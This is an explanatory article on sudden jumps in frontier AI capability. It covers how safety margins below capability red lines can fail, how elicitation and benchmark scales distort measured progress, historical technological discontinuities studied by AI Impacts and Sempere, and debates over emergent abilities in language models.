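# The empirical record of sudden jumps in frontier AI capability

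## What a sudden jump is and why safety margins depend on it

A sudden jump in AI capability is an improvement much larger than the earlier pace of progress gave reason to expect. The term is used mainly for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, such as the newest versions of OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. All three companies test their models for abilities that could do serious harm, and all three have published safety frameworks with red lines, which are levels of capability at which a developer or a government has said it will stop, restrict or add safeguards. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) compared the companies and found that the wording varies a good deal. For example, OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks describes what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level describes how much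 extra harm would follow.

Developers test models only at intervals, so one who puts the red line exactly where harm begins may discover that a model is already past it. The usual remedy is to draw the line lower and leave a margin, as toxicologists do with chemicals. *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), a paper from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how they take the highest dose that caused no harm in an experiment and divide it by a safety factor, often 100. This includes a factor of ten because people may be more sensitive than laboratory animals, and another factor of ten because some people are more sensitive than others. METR (2024), a research non-profit that tests AI models, suggested a similar margin for AI to cover improvements that a developer makes before the next round of tests, or that outsiders make after stealing a model.

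The analogy is imperfect because a regulator can fix a dose, while AI capability keeps rising between tests and may rise unevenly. A safety margin for AI therefore has to cover that rise as well as the uncertainty.

### Four things people call a jump

A level shift is a one-off step up, after which progress continues from the higher level. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress, with or without a step. Statisticians separate the two with a regression, which *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of school closures during the pandemic, writes as

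$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 X + \beta_3 TX$$

Here *T* is time counted from the suspected break, and *X* is 0 before the break and 1 after it. The size of the step is β₂ and the change in slope is β₃. Estimating a slope takes at least two measurements on each side of the break. On the day a surprising AI model comes out, there is only one measurement after the break, so nobody can yet tell whether it marks a step, the start of a faster trend, or both. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, fitted one line to reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and a separate line to the rest, so that the break could include a step, a new slope, or both.

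Smooth progress can also look like a jump when it crosses a threshold. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right. With a 4% chance of error at each step, it finishes the task about 2% of the time. Halving the error to 2% raises the success rate to 13%, a second halving raises it to 37%, and a third raises it to 61%. The error has fallen at a steady rate, but an observer who records only whether the model succeeds more often than not sees three failures and then a new ability. The ability is real, and anyone who had tracked the error per step could have predicted roughly when it would arrive. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to task length: the longest task a model can finish at a fixed success rate grows roughly in inverse proportion to its error per step. If the error keeps halving at regular intervals, that length therefore grows exponentially.

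Finally, some apparent jumps are artefacts of a change in the test rather than in the model. In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake in its analysis, which lowered the scores of recent models by up to 20% (METR, 2026). If the mistake had made scores too low instead of too high, correcting it would have looked like progress.

An advance can also surprise forecasters while staying on trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* avoids this confusion by comparing an advance with extrapolated past progress rather than with people's expectations, and measures the difference in years of progress that arrived early. The distinction matters most for exponential trends. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about elevenfold in two years, so a forecaster who expects the next two years to add only as much as the last two will greatly underestimate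 the growth even when it stays on trend.

### When a margin holds

Let *r* be the rate of progress and *T* the time between tests. Let *L* be the largest level shift that could happen between two tests, and *E* the amount by which a test may understate what a model can do, through weak elicitation (a poor effort to draw out the model's best performance) or noisy measurement. The margin *M* holds if

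$$M > rT + L + E$$

In an invented example, harm begins at 100 on some scale and the developer draws the red line at 80, leaving a margin of 20. Capability rises 1 point a month, tests are six months apart, the largest level shift is 5 points, and a test may underestimate a model's level by up to 4 points. In the worst case, a model scores just under 80 and nobody acts, although its true level is almost 84. Six months of ordinary progress bring its successor to about 90, and a level shift brings it to about 95. The next test then shows that the successor is over the red line, while it is still about 5 points below the level where harm begins.

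Changing any one of the four numbers is enough to use up the margin:

| Case | Progress between tests | Largest level shift | Test error | Margin needed (20 available) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned | 1 × 6 = 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Progress doubles in speed | 2 × 6 = 12 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| The next test comes six months late | 1 × 12 = 12 | 5 | 4 | 21 |
| A bigger step than foreseen | 6 | 12 | 4 | 22 |
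| Weak elicitation | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |

The time between tests is the number a developer controls most directly, within limits. METR (2024) designed its example test protocol so that a small team could finish a round in about a month. *T* also includes any months the developer needs to build safeguards after a bad result, because capability keeps rising during that work.

More frequent testing helps a lot with a slope change, but it doesn't help with a level shift. If a new model is 12 points better than its predecessor, it is 12 points better whether the last test was six months ago or last week. The only things that help are a wider margin or a test during training, before the full step has occurred. The size of *L* is also the hardest number to know in advance. Past steps are the obvious guide, but larger ones may be possible.

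Smooth threshold crossing adds no extra term to the margin, as long as the developer measures the margin on a scale where progress is steady. The success rate on the 100-step task does not rise steadily. The first halving of the error added about 12 points and the next added about 23, so a developer who estimated *r* from the first halving would have set the margin at about half of what the second required.

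### Elicitation

Elicitation covers the prompts testers write, the tools they supply, the computation they let a model use, and sometimes additional training. A large part of it is the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and continue working for many steps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that published scores reflect both a model's abilities and what its scaffold lets it do. When two teams test two models with different scaffolds, they are partly comparing the scaffolds.

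METR tried to measure how large this error can be by testing GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on 195 moderately easy tasks such as building a small web server. With a simple scaffold, the raw model succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, succeeded 30% of the time. METR then added better tools and prompts, plus a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Testing only the raw model would therefore have missed most of the capability it had after further training. METR had reasons to think the gap between 5% and 30% was too large, including that it spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. It also expected that further work could still improve the June version's performance.

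The computation models use during a test has since become a bigger part of the problem. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models far larger budgets of tokens, the word fragments models read and write, and let them submit answers repeatedly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, scores rose by about 12 percentage points on average, give or take 11, when the budget went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. Scores rose by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points.

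The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so the exact figure deserves little weight. The pattern across model generations is more worrying for safety margins. On FrontierMath, the two oldest of the six models levelled off early, while newer ones generally kept improving as the test budget grew. If a developer keeps the budget fixed for consistency, *E* may therefore grow with each generation, and the developer can miss a real jump. Raising the budget between two tests can also make scores jump when capability has not. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing generations at matched budgets, which addresses both problems.

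### Three ways to measure capability

The simplest measure is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Scores near 0% or 100% carry almost no information. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-2, from 2019, and its weaker predecessor would both score zero on FrontierMath. A benchmark is saturated when models score so near the top that it can't separate them. A large level shift between two models can leave the score unchanged if both are too weak or both are too strong for the test.

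Ho and colleagues got around this by stitching many benchmarks into one scale, which became the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It rests on a single equation:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the capability of model *m*, *D* is the difficulty of benchmark *b*, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and α that best reproduce all the known scores. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still be compared through other models that share benchmarks with both.

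The slope explains why the same progress can look abrupt on one benchmark and gradual on another. Epoch AI gives the example of two equally difficult benchmarks, the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and the machine-learning tasks of WeirdML. An increase from 140 to 150 on the index raises the predicted score from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

The zero and the unit of the index are arbitrary. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty leaves each predicted score unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to conclude that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Differences in points are meaningful, so one can ask whether the index gained more points this year than last. The index also assumes that one number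 can describe a model, which works poorly for specialized models.

An index of this kind can also help detect a slope change, though not quickly or reliably. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace of progress became detectable two to three months after it began. When they simulated data with no acceleration, the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. A developer who relies on it will either use an outdated *r* for a few months or react to many false alarms.

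METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, paid skilled professionals to attempt software tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length *t*. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

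*h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, and β determines how fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve and was four to six times shorter. Neither horizon measures how long the AI works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and was inconsistent on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

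Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor does not always require the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Steady improvement in ability would look like a sudden jump as the horizon passed through the easier range.

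The fitted curve can also lower a model's time horizon when its results improve. METR altered the results of Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model, so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve could then drop more steeply.

The larger problem is that METR has too few long tasks. Its intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any single model's figure, because a batch of unusually easy or hard tasks shifts all the models together. But a red line applies to a single model. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, METR's central estimate was low by nearly two and a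 half doublings, or about 17 months of progress at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025.

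## Jumps in the history of technology: the AI Impacts study, 2015–2020

The largest jump that a safety margin has to cover is hard to estimate from AI alone because the record is short. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches how advanced AI may develop, studied older technologies, which have a longer record. They wanted a base rate, meaning how often jumps occurred in comparable past cases, as a starting estimate that facts about AI could raise or lower. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which they expanded until April 2020, they explained that people disagreed about whether AI would advance in jumps, and that the answer affects which work is useful. If AI keeps to its trends, it makes sense to ask when those trends will reach human-level ability, but if a jump is likely, it makes more sense to ask how to prepare for it or get some warning.

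### How the group measured a jump

The researchers collected about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* (2019), many came from questions on Facebook and Quora and from a bounty on the group's website, and some came from image searches for abrupt graphs. For each suggestion they pursued, the researchers picked a metric and looked for historical figures. A new cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, might improve the amount one worker can clean in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth, or the number of injuries, and improving one does not necessarily improve the others. The choice of metric depended a good deal on which data they could find.

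They then worked out the past rate of progress at each point in the series. They treated progress as linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and averaged it from an earlier data point up to the last one before the suspected jump. The size of the jump in years is

$$\text{discontinuity} = \frac{x_{\text{new}} - x_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here *x* is the level of the metric, *t* is the date and *r* is the past rate per year. In an example from AI Impacts, a metric had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the formula uses the logarithm of *x*, so that every doubling counts as the same amount of progress.

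Because of the subtraction, a trend that stalls for a century and then makes up all the lost progress at once counts as having no discontinuity. That is reasonable for a historian, but a developer with a safety margin would still see the whole gain arrive between two tests.

AI Impacts called a discontinuity moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years of progress, and large if it was worth more. A researcher also judged whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend. If the earlier data were so sparse or noisy that many lines could fit them, the discontinuity didn't count as robust, whatever its size.

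### How often jumps occurred

The group studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty trends had at least one discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress, and fifteen had at least one equal to more than a century. Many had several, for a total of 88, of which 39 were large. Only 14 of the large ones passed the robustness test, and these occurred in 12 of the 38 trends (32%).

Ten events caused those 14 jumps, since one event can affect several trends. They were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and a ceramic superconductor. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) wrote that more work might change the list by one or two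 entries, and that she would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three.

The rate of large robust discontinuities depends on how it is calculated. On average, they made up 1.4% of the new data points in a trend. The average trend had one per thousand years. Pooling the years of all the trends gives a rate of about 0.02% a year, but that figure is low partly because some trends include thousands of years with poor data.

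The choice between these rates matters greatly for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that AI sets ten new records a year on some metric. At 1.4% per record, the chance of at least one large robust jump in a year is about 13%, more than a hundred times what the yearly rate implies. Neither rate is clearly right. Jumps come from new products, which is a reason to use the per-record rate. But AI companies release models far more often than shipyards launched record-breaking ships, so each release has less new work behind it.

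The kind of metric also mattered. AI Impacts distinguished features, which are good to have but aren't the main purpose of the work, from performance measures, which come close to that purpose.

| Kind of trend | Trends | With a jump over 10 years | With a jump over 100 years | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature (e.g. ship size) | 16 | 13 | 11 | 4.6 |
| Technical feature (e.g. light intensity) | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1.0 |
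| Product performance (e.g. cotton ginned per person per day) | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| All others | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) offers one possible explanation. People search hard for improvements on the metrics they care about most, and there are usually many small ones to find. If the same holds for AI, general capability should rise more smoothly than specific dangerous abilities that no developer is trying to improve. Red lines often concern such abilities, which may be more likely to jump than overall trends suggest.

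But the table contains less independent evidence than its totals suggest. At least 37 of the 88 jumps come from four overlapping trends in the heights of structures, which had at least five jumps each, and two measures of the size of British warships, which had 17 between them. Builders can also make a ship or a tower much larger just by spending more.

### How the jumps came about

Nuclear weapons are the best-known case. Engineers compare explosives by how many kilograms of TNT it would take to match one kilogram of the explosive. Grace writes that chemical explosives went from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale over about a thousand years, which is two doublings. Fat Man, the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, reached about 4,500, which is eleven more doublings. At one doubling every 500 years, those eleven would have taken about 5,500 years. Using its full data, AI Impacts'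 *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) estimates that the jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and over 3,000 years under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

The atomic bomb brought no clear gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. An additional bomb of Fat Man's type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or about $111,000 if development costs are spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. AI Impacts rightly calls this evidence weak. The TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb, and the atomic bomb's price comes from an anecdote about an admiral talking to an airman before take-off.

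Grace lists several things that set nuclear weapons apart, including a newly discovered source of energy, a sudden investment of about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, and a chain reaction that needs a minimum amount of material. The timing of the discovery matters more for advance warning. The United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as it realised that one was feasible. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) infers from this that the idea arrived only after the bomb was already worth building. Nobody had built small, unprofitable nuclear weapons in the decades before, so there was no trend to watch. If AI research makes a discovery of that kind, earlier benchmark scores will not predict it.

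The first non-stop transatlantic flight, by contrast, grew out of gradual progress. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in a modified bomber at about four times the speed of the fastest liner, a discontinuity of 351 years in one of the trends. Aircraft had been improving since 1903, but none had the range to cross some 1,600 miles of ocean, so sixteen years of gains in speed entered the record at once. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' first aircraft could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of a record liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. Even that overstates its lead, since she compares a top speed with an average.

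Ballistic missiles are a clearer example. They fly unpowered for most of the journey, so they can cross the Atlantic only if they start at about 7,000 knots. The fastest aircraft in the previous record had reached 288 knots. Any missile that crossed therefore had to break the trend, and in 1957 the Soviet R-7 did so, about 500 years ahead of it. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted this. A margin based on rocket speed could have held, but one based on how fast a weapon could cross the ocean would have failed without warning. The same is true of the 100-step task in the previous section, where error per step corresponds to rocket speed.

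Whether the first transatlantic telegraph cable counts as a jump depends on the length of the message. Until 1858, a message between London and New York went by ship and took over a week. The cable carried 98 words in 16 hours, and it failed after about a month. AI Impacts calculated a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a 140-character message, but the ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The next working cable came eight years later and counted as another jump, of 1,335 years, partly because the researchers usually waited for two jumps in a row before they adopted a new, faster trend.

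The jump in superconductors began a period of faster progress. These materials carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. From 1911 to 1986, the record for that temperature rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year to around 30 K, which seemed to be the limit under the accepted theory. In 1987, the ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇ reached more than 90 K. AI Impacts calculated that this jump equaled 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, fourteen times as fast as before.

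This combination was common. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She called this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds for AI, a developer who has just seen a level shift should also raise the estimate of *r*, the rate of progress in the margin formula, because both terms are likely to grow at once. Some discontinuities were not followed by faster progress. After the Egyptian pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. Progress also sometimes sped up without a discontinuity. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the yearly gain in the land speed record rose from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, yet no single record was more than ten years ahead of linear progress across the whole series. The formula can therefore fail to account for a change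 in slope that would quickly use up any margin.

Neither of the study's two AI trends had a discontinuity of more than ten years' progress. AlexNet, a neural network, entered the annual ImageNet picture-labelling competition in 2012 and mislabelled 16.4% of the pictures. Every team in the previous two years had mislabelled at least 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* (2020) puts AlexNet 3 years ahead of the trend by raw error rate, 4 by the logarithm of the error, and 6 by one divided by the error. None of these figures is firm, because the trend rests on only two earlier years of competition. Computer chess has a much longer record. The rating of the best program on a Swedish list rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend, in 2008, stood out to Grace.

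### A less selective sample

AI Impacts looked for trends that people already suspected of jumping, so it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump. However, the researchers may have missed some jumps because they followed some trends for only part of their history. The bound is also for technology in general, and AI could be unusual. AI Impacts thought a large jump was unlikely for a technology one knows nothing else about, and found the arguments that advanced AI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so". Grace raised her own estimate of how common jumps are during the work. She had taken the difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that jumps were rare, but the group then found many where it hadn't been looking for them.

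In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, researcher and forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably had no special interest in jumps, read about each and judged whether its history contained one. Nineteen did, 13 might have and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big (24% of the 50 technologies), including those in printing, aviation, radar and aluminium production. He guessed that a third of the 12 would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' rules, which gave 4 technologies in 50, or 8%, and he rounded this up to about 10%.

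Sempere also estimated that the big jumps, excluding printing, took an average of 88 years to arrive, counting from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever came later. That is roughly a 1% chance per year for a technology that has a jump at some point, or 0.1% for one that may never have one. For AI, he raised his estimates to a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point and 2% a year if there is one, and said he had no principled method for doing so.

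Sempere's list is weaker evidence because it relies on judgement instead of measurement. He suspected that his interest in jumps would make him see too many. Readers disputed several of the 12 when he posted the list under *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, a debate between Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. For example, Sempere had counted the MOSFET, the kind of transistor that made integrated circuits practical, as a jump. One reader replied that early MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they competed with. Another cited figures showing that growth in computation per dollar hardly changed when the MOSFET appeared in 1959.

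A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two samples. AI Impacts had studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Without one doubtful case, the rate is three in seven, so Sempere's guess of a third looks slightly low, though he replied that eight cases are too few to tell. The researcher also suspected that a broad field such as robotics would be more likely to contain a jump than a narrow one such as condoms. When Sempere sorted his list by breadth, big jumps were equally common in both groups, at 24%, and only medium ones were more common in broad fields, at 29% against 10%.

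A reader of the debate raised a more basic problem with applying such rates to AI. The 24% covers a technology's whole history, while people who worry about AI mostly care about a jump around the time it reaches human level. At Sempere's 2% a year, the chance of a jump in a particular five-year period is about 10%, assuming AI is a technology that jumps. The same reasoning slightly strengthens the case for safety margins, because a jump defeats a margin only if it begins below the red line and ends beyond the level where harm starts.

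### How much depends on the curve

British warships show how far the assumed curve can change the result. In AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the researchers first modelled the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest ships as a straight line until 1804 and an exponential after that. This gave eleven discontinuities between 1701 and 1867, the largest of them 77 years, for the iron-hulled *Warrior* of 1860. They then tried a hyperbola:

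$$\text{tonnage} = \left(\frac{1}{c \cdot \text{year} + d}\right)^{1/3}$$

It fitted the data well, and on this curve no discontinuity exceeded ten years.

The hyperbola gives this result partly because it predicts infinite tonnage in about 1869, when the denominator reaches zero with the constants *c* and *d* that fit these ships. The curve passes every finite tonnage before then, so a ship from 1860 can be at most about nine years early.

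The *Great Eastern*, an 1858 passenger ship, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship afloat. Its tonnage was 416 years ahead of the exponential curve and 11 years ahead of the hyperbola. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere instead counted the years until a longer ship appeared, in 1899, which makes the jump 41 years. This method doesn't require choosing a curve, but it gives an answer only once another ship has caught up, so it can't help someone decide how wide a margin to leave.

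Sempere also studied record times for travelling around the world and measured each jump both in days saved and on a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the time counts as an equal improvement.

| Record | Jump in days saved | Jump in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1586, early followers of the first two voyages | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870, ocean liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
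| 1931, aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961, Yuri Gagarin's orbit | 1 year | 27.5 years |

The first human spaceflight is almost exactly on trend when journey times are measured in days. But a straight line through these records soon predicts negative journey times, so a logarithmic scale is probably better. For most AI metrics, there is no such obvious reason to prefer one scale. AlexNet was 3 or 6 years ahead of trend, depending on the scale.

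Whether progress looks continuous also depends on the time window. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives the example of world economic output. Over 10,000 years, output fits a single accelerating curve, so one could call its growth continuous, but the Industrial Revolution still appears sudden on a scale of millennia.

When jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, a slow technology also needs a much smaller improvement than a fast one to register a ten-year jump. Before 1945, ten years of progress in explosives was an improvement of little more than 1%. The AI task lengths Kwa and colleagues measured doubled every seven months, so ten years of progress at that rate would multiply them by more than 100,000. In the discussion of Sempere's base rate, one reader imagined a secret American AI project costing about $1 trillion when the largest known projects cost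 about $100 million. At the rate AI computation was growing, that ten-thousandfold increase would have counted as slightly less than four years of progress.

The absence of ten-year jumps in chess and image recognition is weak reassurance, because a safety margin for AI usually has to last for months. A jump equal to one year of progress could use up that margin and still fall far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. The formula is still useful if its result is measured in months, as in later work on language models.

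### Whether continuity is the right thing to ask about

Some readers thought the exercise uninformative. One, responding to Sempere, called the distinction between continuous and discontinuous progress "almost completely useless for AI risk", because anyone with enough archives, hindsight and variables can find something that rose smoothly, which a few specialists may have watched for years without knowing what it would lead to. The critic preferred to ask whether a development was abrupt for the other people it affected, and wondered how gradual the progress of large ships had seemed to the Aztecs.

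Sempere replied that he hadn't explained jumps away like this. He counted radar as a big discontinuity, even though it improved over several versions during the Second World War, because the improvements came so fast. Radar also met the critic's test, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies used it. If he had explained away some jumps, the true share would be higher than 24%.

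Sempere defends his count in his reply but doesn't explain why smooth metrics matter. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that if progress is continuous, people overseeing AI can notice when a critical quantity starts rising more steeply and slow down or pause, a chance they usually don't get if progress is truly discontinuous. AI Impacts had similarly argued in 2015 that finding metrics that don't change abruptly helps people avoid surprises, because those metrics are the easiest to forecast.

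The critic is right that a smooth curve found afterwards doesn't protect anyone. A trend gives useful warning only if someone could have picked the metric in advance and known how it related to the harm. Someone could have done this for missiles, because rocket speeds were rising and the physics linked speed to range. The record of explosives, at least, offered no such warning of nuclear weapons, and only a few years before the bomb most physicists didn't think one was possible.

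The same readers disagreed about GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Sempere thought it might be a discontinuity because it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), while the largest earlier language model, released only a few months before, had 17 billion. Another reader answered that GPT-3's text prediction had improved in line with a known scaling law, so any jump was in how much OpenAI had chosen to spend. A third also doubted that GPT-3 was a jump but objected to judging it by text prediction alone, arguing that a model could stay exactly on that trend and still improve suddenly at reasoning, common sense or writing code.

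## Emergent abilities and GPT-4, 2020–2023

The disagreement over GPT-3 reflects a wider puzzle, which Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues described in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). A language model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, training data and computation, so they can forecast a larger model's loss. Particular skills improve much less regularly. On some tasks, performance stays near zero while models grow a hundredfold or more, then rises.

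OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes. The versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, where guessing earns 25%. Every version of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

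Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's individual skills to daily weather, which varies much more than seasonal averages do. Any single skill accounts for a tiny part of what a model predicts, so it can change quickly while the average barely moves. They worried that a harmful ability could appear the same way. Developers might not think to test for it, because people can give a language model any input and nobody can try them all.

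"Abrupt" in these examples means abrupt as models get bigger. The largest GPT-3 model was 13 times the size of the next largest, so the graph can't show whether addition improved steadily between those sizes. Such a jump becomes a level shift between two safety tests only if a developer increases model size by a similar factor between them.

### The evidence for emergence

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

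One of their examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given a single example to follow, GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes, which took up to about 5 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. GPT-3's developers suspected that its architecture caused the failure and suggested a different one. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, later scored above chance without that change, so greater scale was enough.

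The threshold for a given task also differs between models. GPT-3 started to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10²² training operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10²³. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA were near chance, a PaLM with only 62 billion parameters did better, perhaps because Google had trained it on better data. A red line based only on training computation would therefore be a poor guide to a model's abilities.

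Some techniques for drawing out a model's abilities also began to help only in larger models. Asking a model to write out its intermediate steps helped only models trained with around 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions worsened the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer but improved that of a model with 68 billion, and other researchers soon got it to work at 11 billion. This dependence on scale makes weak elicitation, *E* in the margin formula, harder to rule out. A developer who drops a technique because it doesn't help this year's model may underestimate what next year's model can do.

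### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right, which is the same effect as in the earlier example of the 100-step task. If each of ten steps succeeds with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability *p*¹⁰:

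| Chance of success at each step | Steps right out of ten, on average | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The middle column rises gradually, while the last rises sharply. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. A model with a 0.1% chance of answering each question correctly will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times out of ten, so it looks incapable even though it gets half the steps right.

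Schaeffer and colleagues combined this with the smooth fall in loss. If the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters *N*, a model gets an answer of *L* tokens right with probability

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx \left[e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\right]^{L}$$

where *c* and α are constants and α is negative. This fits the GPT-3 figures for three-digit addition surprisingly well. A curve through 8% at 13 billion parameters and 80% at 175 billion gives about 0.6% at 6 billion, in line with the observed "less than 1%". That is only a weak check, since two of the three points fix the curve.

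"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When the researchers gave credit only for fully correct answers, the ability appeared to emerge suddenly as the models got larger. They then scored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them, and the improvement became gradual. When they added many more test questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original scoring.

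The researchers next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks that had supplied many of Wei and colleagues' examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities Wei had listed there appeared under one of two metrics, which check whether the answer exactly matches the target or whether the model gives the correct option the highest probability. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. Long answers can't explain those jumps, since the model only has to pick one option.

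Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced apparent jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cutoff as successes, the networks seemed to gain the ability to reconstruct photographs all at once.

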